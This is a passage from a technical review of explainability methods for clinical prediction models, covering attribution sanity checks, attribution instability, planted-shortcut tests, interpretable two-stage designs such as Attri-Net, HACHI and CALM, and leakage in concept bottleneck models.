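| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Fan and colleagues call the last three unreliable. DeepLIFT, which passes differences in activity back through the network layer by layer, did worse than random highlighting only on networks with attention. GIM, which adjusts gradients to suit attention in language models, showed no advantage here. Chance alone would produce at least six wins in nine comparisons about a quarter of the time and at least seven about 9% of the time, so the win counts alone don't show that any of the three is better than chance.

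They recommend against using SHAP and LIME for deep clinical models because both take too long to run. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and Chefer was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients.

That recommendation is too broad for a doctor who only wants to understand one patient, because three hundred hours works out to about eight seconds per patient. The recommendation also concerns Kernel SHAP, which samples combinations of inputs from a long record, whereas REFINE has 18 inputs and uses a forest, for which TreeSHAP is fast and exact. LIME had only 200 samples per explanation, so more samples might have helped it, though they would have required more computation.

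The scores only count wins, so they don't show how large the margins were, and removing events from a record again produces unrealistic patients. Ketoacidosis was also very rare. The Transformer was right on 99.7% of samples but had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of only 0.09. Both figures can be true only if fewer than four samples in a thousand were positive. A random 1,000 samples would therefore include about three cases, so the test gives almost no evidence of how well any method explains a correct warning.

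### Scrambling the model

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing an explanation by replacing the trained network's parameters with random numbers and computing the explanation again. An explanation that barely changes can't depend on what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two well-known image methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed this test. Their maps had looked convincing and scored well on other measures.

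Analysts can randomise a model's layers all at once or one after another, then measure how similar the new explanations are to the old ones (*Unifying VXAI*, 2025). In a companion test, they shuffle the outcomes among the training cases and retrain the model. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) notes that this is very slow because networks take a long time to memorise meaningless labels. The result can depend on the model as well as the explanation method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), one method failed on one of the object detectors tested.

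Passing is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because an explanation that changes when the parameters change could still be wrong both times. Failing is more informative. REFINE's decoder fails if we treat it as an explanation of the whole model, because its coefficients would stay the same even if the forest gave random outputs.

However, the decoder would pass the shuffled-outcome test. If an analyst shuffled the later answers to a single standardised item among 3,000 patients, the item would have no real correlation between visits. The estimate of B would then be close to zero, and the decoder coefficient would usually exceed 50 in absolute value, with a random sign. The decoder does depend on the data, but only through the estimate of B.

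### Retraining on other patients or choosing another model

The explanation of a model's predictions can change when the model is retrained on a slightly different sample of patients. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained neural networks on bootstrap resamples of 4,434 people from the Framingham heart study. One network's SHAP values ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure as the two most important of the six predictors, while those of other networks ranked them last.

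Matijevic and Yau propose training one network with a penalty for differences between its predictions and those of networks trained on resampled data. On Framingham, this cut the average gap from the resampled networks' median prediction from 0.088 to 0.057. They say the method keeps interpretability because a single network has a single set of SHAP values. But in SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients, the correlation between those values and an ordinary network's was only 0.53. That comparison doesn't show whether the penalised network's ranking would hold if it were trained on a new sample.

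Overlapping inputs make some instability unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are collinear (strongly correlated and interchangeable), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose sad mood and loss of interest are equally useful, and one training run relies mostly on sad mood while another relies mostly on loss of interest. Both models forecast equally well. A faithful ranking has to reverse between the two models, and avoiding that instability requires calling a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

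Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. For boosted trees, their formula for how much the favoured input is overweighted is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. This gives 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9. They also argue informally, outside their computer-checked proof, that the imbalance in random forests shrinks as the number of trees grows. This should favour REFINE's forest over the boosted models Strobl compared it with. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. The averaged values are more stable, but they no longer describe the one model that a clinic uses.

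Some investigators compare many models of nearly equal accuracy, called a Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature importance ranking from the single best tree with that from 10,000 good trees. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset and −0.22 for a bank dataset. Using the best 100 trees raised these to 0.89 and 0.64. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* cites a comparison of intensive care mortality models by Stenwig and colleagues, in which the effects of individual features differed considerably between models and often contradicted medical theory.

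In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) found more consistent results. They trained 100 random forests on resamples of 34,646 adults who had completed the PHQ-4, a four-question mental health screen, and the effects of age, sex and education were consistent across the forests. But the forests predicted symptoms from demographics and the time of day, which overlap far less than sad mood and loss of interest do. All 100 models were also of the same type, and *CASHomon Sets* (2026) found that the choice of model type can substantially change which features matter most.

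A method can be stable without being faithful. One that printed the same list for every model would be perfectly stable, and REFINE's decoder is stable across different forests for much the same reason. Resampling the patients is a fairer test because it changes B. Strobl already trained REFINE on 100 resamples of each cohort, so he could publish the range of each decoder coefficient with almost no extra work. If low energy's coefficient for later mood were negative in 60 resamples and positive in 40, a psychiatrist would know not to interpret its sign.

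### From a raw answer to a forecast

Most of these tests need an attribution that runs from the raw answers to the forecast. For a two-stage model, the chain rule from calculus supplies one. If k is a raw item, l a stabilised item and j a forecast item, then for a patient with answers x

$$E_{kj}(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{16} e_{kl}(x)\,\beta_{lj}$$

Here e is the effect of the raw item on a stabilised item, β is the decoder's coefficient, and E is the effect of the raw item on the forecast. The sum covers all 16 stabilised items because the forest can use one raw answer to compute any of them.

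Only the decoder's coefficients, β, are the same for every patient; the forest's response to an answer can vary. In the earlier two-item example, an extra point of low energy raised stabilised mood by 0.16, stabilised energy by 0.20 and the mood forecast by 0.2. For a patient whose other answers lead to different branches of the forest, the same extra point might raise stabilised mood by only 0.10 and stabilised energy still by 0.20. The mood forecast would then not change, since 3.33 × 0.10 − 1.67 × 0.20 ≈ 0. Because this difference comes from the forest, an analyst has to examine the forest patient by patient, with SHAP or a similar tool.

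The analyst would measure e by adding a point to the answer and rerunning the forest, or would use Shapley values instead of the effects. The formula is exact either way because the decoder is linear. Chen and colleagues give a general method for longer chains in which every model can be nonlinear, such as a bank's loan model that takes another company's credit score as an input. The method is fast but only approximates the Shapley values.

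Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, use the chain rule to carry attributions from internal features of an Alzheimer's language model back to its inputs. Oded and Shahar (2026), in *INTERVenE*, compute attributions through the internal features of an intensive care model, but caution that the results describe local sensitivity and don't fully account for an individual prediction.

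A sampling-based version of SHAP would add sampling error, which the decoder's large coefficients would multiply. TreeSHAP avoids this error. An analyst who has to sample could apply SHAP directly to the final forecasts, so that the decoder doesn't multiply separate errors.

### A proposed test with a planted shortcut

An analyst could find out which parts of a two-stage model reveal a fault by planting a shortcut, which is a covariate that predicts the outcome in the training hospital but nowhere else. *Table2Image* (2024) similarly added a feature to ordinary tables that predicted the label in training and was random at test time, but it measured accuracy rather than explanations. The test below is a proposal that Strobl did not run on REFINE.

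Take the single item with a correlation of 0.5 between visits, and let it be sad mood. Give each training patient a tag that could stand for one of two intake nurses. The first nurse's tag goes to 80% of the patients whose later sad mood is above average and to 20% of the rest. In a second hospital, a coin flip decides the tag. The tag enters the first stage alongside age and sex. If a linear first stage learns the training data perfectly, the results are:

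| | No tag | Tag, training hospital | Tag, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder coefficient | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forward correlation | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Backward correlation | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The tag, like age and sex, has no effect on the decoder. With a full questionnaire, a cosine computed from the decoder wouldn't change either. Both correlations improve on held-out patients from the training hospital, so the faulty model would score better on Strobl's measures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models that rely on such shortcuts are common in medical tasks.

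Anyone who examined the first stage would find the fault. Switching a patient's tag changes the stabilised score by 0.38 and the forecast by 0.76, and SHAP values for the first stage would include the tag as an input. A display of stabilised scores would help less, because it would place some patients with average answers about 0.6 standard deviations above or below average without showing why.

Someone still has to recognise the tag as a shortcut. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays partly by using the left and right markers. The explanations faithfully highlighted these markers just as they highlighted cloudy areas of the lung, so only someone who knew how X-rays are made could tell which was the mistake. An input called "intake nurse" would look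 odd to most psychiatrists, but shortcuts in real records can be less obvious. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) points out that hospitals order different tests, so ordinary test results can reveal where a patient was treated.

A second version of the test would plant the shortcut in a questionnaire item, for example by overwriting baseline restlessness with the tag. B would change because later sad mood would help to reconstruct baseline restlessness, and a psychiatrist who saw B might question the weight linking the two. The decoder would also change, although inversion could spread the change over many coefficients. Running both versions would show how much a reader's chance of finding a shortcut depends on whether it enters through an item or a covariate.

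## Other medical models that end in a transparent step

The planted tag did not show up in REFINE's decoder because it entered through the first stage. Several other medical models also end in a simple step, such as a sum or a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Such a tag would be much easier to find in some of these models. How easy depends mostly on whether the last step receives a patient's answers, a picture, a yes or no, or a row of unlabelled numbers.

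### Rebuilding the answers before predicting

The model most similar to REFINE that Strobl found is AICNN, the Attribution-based Interpretable Classification Neural Network, which Shi and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in July 2025. A neural network turns the patient's data into an embedding, a list of numbers with no set meaning, and then rebuilds readable features from the embedding. A linear step uses those features to make the prediction.

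The rebuilt features have a column for each possible value of each input, so a QIDS-SR item would take up four columns and the whole questionnaire 64. If a patient answers 2 for insomnia, the true values are 1 under "insomnia = 2" and 0 under the other three answers, but the network might return 0.8 under "insomnia = 2" and 0.15 under "insomnia = 3". Each column has its own coefficient, so the linear step can give more weight to the difference between 2 and 3 than to the difference between 0 and 1. REFINE's decoder has to give every one-point increase on a stabilised item the same weight.

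Training AICNN reduces both the error in the rebuilt features and the error in the prediction, and a setting called λ controls their relative weight. If only the rebuilding error counted, the columns would match the patient's answers and AICNN would be an ordinary linear model with 64 inputs. With weight only on the prediction error, the network could put its finished forecast in the column labelled "insomnia = 2" and give it a coefficient of 1. Real versions of AICNN fall between these extremes.

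Strobl counts this trade-off against AICNN, since REFINE doesn't have one. But AICNN's rebuilt features are supposed to match the answers the patient has just given, so a clinic can compare the two and treat any difference as an alteration. A difference between a raw answer and REFINE's stabilised item is harder to judge because the preprocessor is supposed to change the answer. The clinic still can't see why AICNN's network returned 0.8 instead of 1, and even a small difference like that could carry information about other symptoms.

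REFINE did better than AICNN in Strobl's experiments, but the conditions were difficult for AICNN. Shi and colleagues designed AICNN for classification, and Strobl used it to forecast scores. He kept the recommended λ of 0.1 and most of the default settings, and the psychosis cohort was probably too small for a neural network.

### A map of the evidence for each disease

*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that checks a chest X-ray for five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. For each finding, a network called the generator produces a map of how every pixel would have to change for the X-ray to look free of that finding. If the patient's heart is a normal size, the map for an enlarged heart should be almost blank.

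To keep the changes realistic, a second network learns to distinguish altered X-rays from real X-rays of people without the finding, and the generator learns to produce altered X-rays that the second network classifies as real. Attri-Net then averages each map over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. Each image is 320 × 320 pixels, so this leaves 100 numbers per finding, which a logistic regression with 100 weights turns into a probability.

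Multiplying the map by the weights gives exactly the terms that the logistic regression adds up. Sun and colleagues show the doctor only the positive terms, so the picture leaves out any evidence against the finding.

Using the maps reduces accuracy very little. On CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, Attri-Net had an average AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.875 for ResNet50, a standard black-box network. On another collection, ChestX-ray8, Attri-Net scored 0.779 and ResNet50 scored 0.778. Both models were well below the best CheXpert result that Sun and colleagues cite, 0.930.

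They also ran a planted-shortcut test much like the one proposed for REFINE. They printed the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The text was legible in the average map for patients with that finding, and by their measure, the strongest 10% of the map's pixels covered 74.7% of the text. When they retrained the model with a penalty for evidence outside the centre of the image, coverage fell to 0.2%.

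The shortcut was easy to find because the first stage outputs a picture laid out like the X-ray, in which anyone can recognise printed text. The 100 weights alone would at most have shown an unusual value near one edge. A display of REFINE's stabilised scores can't reveal a shortcut this way, because a tag only raises or lowers them.

The generator is the opaque part of the model. Because it is also trained on the logistic regression's errors, it could in principle classify the heart from the whole image and then mark a blot anywhere to signal the result. The arithmetic of the last step would still be exact, but the blot wouldn't show the doctor how the heart was assessed. The second network discourages this because a blot would make the altered X-ray look fake.

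Sun and colleagues used ChestX-ray8 to test how much such safeguards matter. They placed one X-ray with a finding beside three without it and measured the share of the evidence that fell on the X-ray with the finding, which would be 25% by chance. A version trained only to predict well scored 44%. Adding the second network and a penalty on large maps raised this to 95%, while the AUC rose only from 0.756 to 0.778.

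Attri-Net's maps were less good at showing where on the X-ray the disease was, even though the model's last step is transparent. Without guidance from radiologists' markings, only 16% of its evidence on ChestX-ray8 fell inside the areas that radiologists had marked, compared with 28% for SHAP applied to ResNet50. Guidance based on at most 76 marked X-rays per finding raised Attri-Net's figure to 33%.

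### Additive models and the asthma curve

An additive model is much more transparent because all of its nonlinearity is in the curves it adds up, one for each input, and a doctor can look at every one.

*Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a pneumonia model of this kind that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk of death. The model had a curve for each input and extra terms for some pairs of inputs. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its curve had only two points, and the point for "yes" was lower than the point for "no". A doctor could look at that graph and object to it without knowing any statistics.

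Because the prediction is a sum, an analyst can also delete the asthma term without changing the other terms. This only partly fixes the problem, because the model would then treat an asthmatic patient like a similar patient without asthma, although the asthmatic patient's risk without extra care is probably higher. The analyst can't tell from the records how much higher, because hospitals gave asthmatic patients that extra care. If the analyst retrained the model without asthma, a related input, such as inhaler use, could start to look protective instead.

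Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, used a small neural network to draw each curve. Their model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after surgery. They trained it on 47,988 operations and tested it on 11,997 more, with 87 deaths in the test set. Its AUC was 0.921, compared with 0.912 for a logistic regression on the same inputs, but the confidence intervals (0.895 to 0.95 and 0.879 to 0.94) mostly overlap. Its average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the few patients who die above everyone else, was lower, at 0.176 against 0.207. That is a drawback when deaths are this rare, and it is not clear that the neural version predicts better.

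The curves make individual predictions easy to check, because anyone who has them can look up how much each value contributes to the score. Lee and colleagues list the largest contributions for two patients who died. Both had an arterial line (a thin tube in an artery that measures blood pressure continuously), which added 0.993 to each score. A lowest diastolic blood pressure of 22 added 0.269 for one patient, and a value of 19 added 0.271 for the other.

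Lee and colleagues warn that a curve in their model may not represent anything physiological, and that changing the input may not change the patient's risk. Anaesthetists tend to use arterial lines for sicker patients and bigger operations, so the 0.993 for an arterial line probably reflects their judgment of the patient and not any danger from the line itself. The curve for time under anaesthesia sloped the wrong way, with shorter operations adding more risk. Lee and colleagues suggest that very long operations were too rare for the model to learn from. A low minimum diastolic pressure raised the predicted risk, but a low average reduced it.

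The two blood pressure curves probably conflict because the inputs overlap. Suppose the minimum and the average always fall together, and a 10-point fall in both should add 0.2 to the score. One model could add 0.1 for each, while another could add 0.5 for the minimum and subtract 0.3 for the average. Both would make the same predictions for every patient, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

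Different curves can also fit about equally well when the inputs don't overlap. A logistic regression is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines, and here it was nearly as accurate as the neural version. For mean arterial pressure in the last ten minutes of surgery, the neural version's curve rises on both sides of 60 mmHg, so a doctor reading it would conclude that both low and high pressure are dangerous. The logistic regression's line can slope only one way, so the same doctor would conclude from it that only one of them is. Each graph describes its model exactly, but it is an unreliable description of surgical patients.

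### Coefficients that depend on the patient

Another option is to leave the inputs as they are and let the flexible part of the model choose the coefficients.

*Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* (Chang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that uses Medicare billing records to predict an unplanned return or death within 30 days of leaving hospital. The model compresses a patient's medical history into five learned numbers and splits each at its median, which gives 2⁵ = 32 groups. It then makes its prediction with a regression whose coefficients can differ between groups. Chang and colleagues trained the model on about 1.2 million hospital stays and tested it on about 400,000. Its AUC was about 0.75, which was competitive with XGBoost and a deep neural network.

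A doctor can look up a patient's group and read off the coefficients that apply, but the whole model is harder to read. It has 3,143 yes-or-no inputs, so a full table for 32 groups could contain about 100,000 coefficients, and these can also vary with time since discharge. The five numbers that define the groups are harder to name than the billing codes, but their cut-offs are fixed and anyone can apply them.

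Chang and colleagues describe post hoc explanation as a way of marketing black boxes and report that SHAP's explanations disagreed with their model's coefficients. Some disagreement is expected, because a SHAP value also depends on how far the patient's input is from the average.

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use a deep network to generate a separate linear model for each case. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the original, named inputs, which a person could check on a calculator. They tested the method on 35 datasets from many fields, not specifically medicine, and found its accuracy comparable to that of black-box models.

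The weights are less informative than they look. Take a patient with a 2 for sad mood, a 1 for low energy and a forecast of 1.6. These three linear models all give exactly that forecast:

- 0.8 × sad mood + 0 × low energy
- 0.5 × sad mood + 0.6 × low energy
- 0.3 × sad mood + 1.0 × low energy

REFINE has the same problem with its decoder, where many ways of splitting the computation give the same forecast. Kadra and colleagues narrow the choice by penalising the total size of the weights. Here the penalty would favour the first model whether or not energy matters, because its weights add up to 0.8 and the others' add up to 1.1 and 1.3.

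The linear model that the network produces for one case must also work for neighbouring cases, which is a more useful constraint. In a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, the linear model for one point correctly classified 84% of its 10 nearest neighbours and 77% of its 200 nearest. So the weights describe something about similar cases, but the network that produces them is as opaque as any other.

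### Questions that a language model answers

Much of what doctors know about a patient is in their notes, and a linear model can't use free text. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) presents HACHI, which turns notes into inputs it can use. An AI agent searches the notes for facts that might predict the outcome, phrases each as a yes-or-no question, and answers the questions for every note. A simple model then gives each question a coefficient. HACHI is a concept bottleneck model because it predicts named concepts first and then predicts the outcome from them. Clinicians review the result, change the instructions or the data, and start another round.

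One of its two tasks was to predict brain injury in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head. In the first round, it produced these five questions:

| Does the note mention... | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| a loss of consciousness? | 2.70 |
| a brain bleed? | 1.74 |
| a neurological event? | 1.58 |
| a Glasgow Coma Scale score? | 1.23 |
| that the patient is seizure-free? | 1.10 |

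Part of the model's strong early performance was spurious, because some of the children had come from other hospitals already diagnosed, and a filter meant to exclude later information had missed some scan results. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from a scan, so a prediction is of little use after one. Another problem was that one question covered only whether the note mentioned a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is. Perfect and terrible scores both counted as yes, so the model was picking up how doctors write their notes.

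The last coefficient looks wrong too. It is positive, so a note that records the absence of seizures raises the predicted risk. Perhaps doctors mostly record this for children they are worried about.

The team removed the problem cases and told the agent to look for facts about the patient. The final questions included loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache and normal gait. The resulting model outperformed PECARN, an established rule for children with head injuries, on the team's own data.

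Reading HACHI's five short questions was enough to find these faults, whereas reading REFINE's decoder can't reveal faults in its forest. HACHI is easier to check partly because its list is short, but mostly because the wording of each question shows what the input is.

The wording of a question can still be too vague. In the second task, predicting kidney injury after surgery, an early question was whether the note mentioned that the patient had no kidney disease, and its coefficient was −0.36. In the second round, the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease, and the coefficient was 1.28. Reviewers worried that doctors would interpret some questions differently, so the third round added examples such as elevated creatinine, and the coefficient was 1.05. These are three different inputs, so the change from 1.28 to 1.05 does not show that kidney disease became less important.

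HACHI doesn't show why the language model answered yes to a question about a particular note. This matters less than in the other designs, because anyone can read the note and answer the question themselves.

### One contribution from each section of a note

*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) presents CALM, an additive model whose inputs are sections of a clinical note, such as present illness or allergies, instead of numbers. CALM runs each section through a language model separately, and each section gets one contribution. The score is the average of the contributions plus a constant. Because the sections are processed separately, the contribution of the allergies section can't depend on anything in the medical history.

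They tested CALM on the admission notes of 9,773 intensive care patients, of whom 1,020 died in hospital. With the largest language model they tried, Qwen3-8B, CALM had an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.874 when the same language model processed the whole note at once. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to average precision, was 0.496 for CALM and 0.532 for the whole-note model. On a second dataset, made up of long discharge notes, CALM did slightly better on this measure than whole-note models with all four language models tested.

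K and colleagues attribute CALM's lower performance on admission notes to its lack of interactions between sections, and they report that adding terms for pairs of sections improves it. Their results support this only weakly, since the pair terms beat plain CALM in 10 of 20 combinations of five language models and four settings. Training CALM to imitate the whole-note model worked better, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 0.496 to as much as 0.517. That closes more than half of the gap without any interactions, so the additive form may reduce performance less than the first comparison suggests.

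CALM also exposed some odd behaviour. It gave "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" different risks, although both mean that the patient is breathing without extra oxygen. Of the eight sections in the admission notes, allergies was one of the two that most influenced predicted death, possibly because entries such as "unable to obtain" indicate patients who are too ill to answer questions.

CALM shows how much each section contributed but not which words were responsible. To identify those words, an analyst would have to read the allergies sections with the highest contributions, or edit one and rerun the model. CALM therefore gives more detail than a single risk score but much less than HACHI.

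### Coefficients on numbers without names

A medical foundation model is a large network that one group trains on a broad collection of medical data and others reuse for their own tasks. The approach that takes the least computation is to keep the network's parameters fixed and fit a logistic regression to the embedding it produces for each patient. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) includes a model of this type. ClinicalModernBERT, a language model for clinical text, embeds the notes from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, and a logistic regression predicts death from the embedding.

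The last step is as transparent as any in this field, with one coefficient for each number in the embedding, but a doctor can't interpret the coefficients because nobody knows what the individual numbers measure. Lipton warns about anonymous features like these. Labelling the numbers afterwards is difficult because an embedding can divide its information among them in many ways, just as REFINE's two stages can split one forecast in many ways. Strobl solved this problem for REFINE by tying each stabilised item to a questionnaire item, but an embedding has no corresponding questionnaire.

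Named inputs don't always make a model easier to interpret. The main model of Bakumenko and colleagues is a logistic regression with two inputs, which are the scores of one network that predicts death from vital signs and another that predicts it from the notes. On 2,448 test patients, the combination had an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.876 for the better network.

In a made-up example, the regression has weights of 0.6 for vital signs and 0.8 for notes, and a patient's standardised scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Vital signs contribute +0.9 and notes −0.4. The doctor can see that the warning comes from the vital signs and that the notes lower the predicted risk, so it might be worth rereading the notes.

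Both inputs have clear names, and a doctor can check the last step in seconds. But each input is already a prediction of death, so nearly everything a doctor would want to question happens before the last step. Bakumenko and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the two networks, so a doctor who wants more detail still has to rely on post hoc attribution.

The table compares the designs by what a reader can check.

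| Model | Last step | Do its inputs have names? | Can a reader check the first stage for one patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFINE | Matrix of coefficients | Yes, questionnaire items | Partly, by comparing stabilised scores with raw answers |
| AICNN | Linear model | Yes, possible answers | Partly, by comparing rebuilt answers with real ones |
| Attri-Net | Logistic regression on 100 numbers per finding | Yes, areas of the X-ray | Partly, by looking at the map |
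| Additive model | Sum of curves | Yes, the original inputs | Yes, by reading the curves |
| Chang and colleagues | Regression that varies across 32 groups | Yes, mostly billing codes | Mostly, by looking up the patient's group |
| Kadra and colleagues | A new linear model for each case | Yes, the original inputs | No, a deep network chooses the weights |
| HACHI | Weighted yes-or-no answers | Yes, written questions | Yes, by reading the note |
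| CALM | Average of contributions | Yes, sections of the note | Partly, by section but not by word |
| Two-network model of Bakumenko and colleagues | Logistic regression on two scores | Yes, vital signs and notes | Only with post hoc attribution |
| Logistic regression on an embedding | Logistic regression | No | Only with post hoc attribution |

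## How learned features come to hold more than their names say

A doctor can check HACHI's inputs by reading the note. When a neural network scores the inputs instead, each feature is named for what its developers trained it to predict, but it may also carry other information about the patient, which researchers call leakage. The linear decoder's coefficients then apply to that information as well as to the named concept. Data cleaning can cause a similar problem before anyone trains a model, if it adds the outcome the model is meant to predict to the input data.

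### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns raw input such as a knee X-ray into a score for each named concept, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The head predicts the outcome from those scores. If a doctor sees that the model has missed a bone spur, she can overwrite that score and the head will recompute the prediction. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named the design in 2020, and arthritis of the knee was one of their examples.

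Training requires cases for which somebody has recorded both the concepts and the outcome. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe the three usual schemes:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the recorded concepts, and the head separately learns to predict the outcome from the recorded concepts.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's scores.
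- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising λ × (concept error) + (outcome error).

With λ at zero, joint training produces an ordinary neural network whose middle features have no reason to match their names.

Most concepts are yes-or-no facts, but the encoder's score for each has many decimal places. The head takes those scores as input during sequential and joint training, so it can learn to use the decimals.

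### Two scores that both mean "present"

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images. One of its concepts is tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which concepts taken from a local biopsy don't cover.

In this example with invented numbers, the only concept is "high-grade tumour", and a score above 0.5 means it is present. Suppose the images contain faint clues to whether the cancer has spread. During joint training, the encoder could learn to give high-grade tumours a score of 0.62 when the image contains those clues and 0.58 when it doesn't. The head computes 100 × (score − 0.60) and converts the result into a probability that the patient needs chemotherapy. A score of 0.62 gives +2, which converts to a probability of 88%, and a score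 of 0.58 gives −2, which converts to 12%.

A doctor who checks the concept will find no mistake, because both patients do have high-grade tumours. Even their scores are the same when rounded to one decimal place. The coefficient of 100 might make her suspicious, but she would have no coefficient to check if the head were another neural network.

The model behaves strangely when she tries to correct it. Suppose she sets the second patient's score to 1 to confirm that the tumour is high-grade, which the model already had right. The head now computes 100 × 0.40 = +40, and the probability of needing chemotherapy jumps from 12% to almost 100%.

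Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head would remove the extra information hidden in the decimals. Independent training also helps, because a head trained only on 0s and 1s can't learn what those decimals mean.

### How researchers measure leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a learned score contains more information about the outcome than the true concept does. In leakage between concepts, the learned scores contain more information about each other than the true concepts do.

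Both measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let c be the true concept, s the learned score and y the outcome. I stands for mutual information and H for the total uncertainty in a quantity. Task leakage for concept i is

$$\text{task leakage}_i=\frac{I(s_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}$$

Leakage between concepts i and j uses a scaled version of mutual information, R, which is defined for any two quantities a and b:

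$$R(a,b)=\frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}},\qquad \text{leakage}_{ij}=R(s_i,s_j)-R(c_i,c_j)$$

Parisini and colleagues count negative results as zero, so both measures run from 0 to 1. Suppose the biopsy example includes 100 patients with high-grade tumours, 50 of whom need chemotherapy. The true concept is the same for all 100, so knowing it doesn't help identify the 50 who need treatment. If the clues in the images were never wrong, the scores of 0.62 and 0.58 would identify those 50 perfectly, and task leakage would be 1.

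Leakage can have no visible effect on ordinary accuracy figures. On a synthetic tabular dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that each got about 99% of both the concepts and the outcomes right. They then replaced every learned score with the true concept. One model did as well as a head trained on the true concepts, while the other did 30 percentage points worse than that head.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on the only medical dataset, a collection of skin lesion images. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

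The measures treat the recorded concepts as the truth, which is a strong assumption in medicine. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on these models. They mark the concepts as subjective in four of the five medical datasets. If an encoder recognised streaks in a skin lesion more reliably than the annotators did, it could predict melanoma better than their labels could, and the formula would count the improvement as leakage.

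This problem is worse for REFINE because nobody has a true value for a stabilised item, so an analyst would have to compare it with the raw answer. Suppose the raw answer for sad mood has a reliability of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.5 with later mood. A perfectly cleaned mood score would have a correlation of 0.5/√0.64 = 0.625, so it would appear to have task leakage even though it contained only mood.

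Leakage between items is harder to justify. In the earlier two-item example, the raw answers for mood and energy share about 0.2 bits of information. After stabilisation, the two items have a correlation of 0.99 and share about 3.0 bits.

### Respiratory distress in intensive care

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe kind of lung failure that hospital records often don't mention. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify it in the records of 1,953 intensive care patients. A clinician had read each patient's notes, radiology reports and heart scans, and judged that 1,030 of them had ARDS.

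The basic model has 14 concepts. Twelve come from SOFA, a scale of organ failure. They are the worst score, the worst first-day score and the average score for each of the lungs, circulation, kidneys and central nervous system. The other two record existing lung disease. A jointly trained network predicts all 14 from 21 measurements and diagnosis codes, then uses them to predict ARDS.

SOFA scores follow fixed rules, so a hospital could calculate them from the full record and give them directly to the head. That would rule out leakage through the scores, because they would not be learned.

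Narain and colleagues then added eight concepts from the patients' notes. They used the language model Llama 3 to answer questions about the notes, such as whether the patient had pneumonia, and fed its answers directly to the head. The leakage figures below are averages over the 14 original concepts.

| | Original concepts | With concepts from notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Share of ARDS patients found | 0.69 | 0.89 |
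| Task leakage | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Leakage between concepts | 0.015 | 0.010 |

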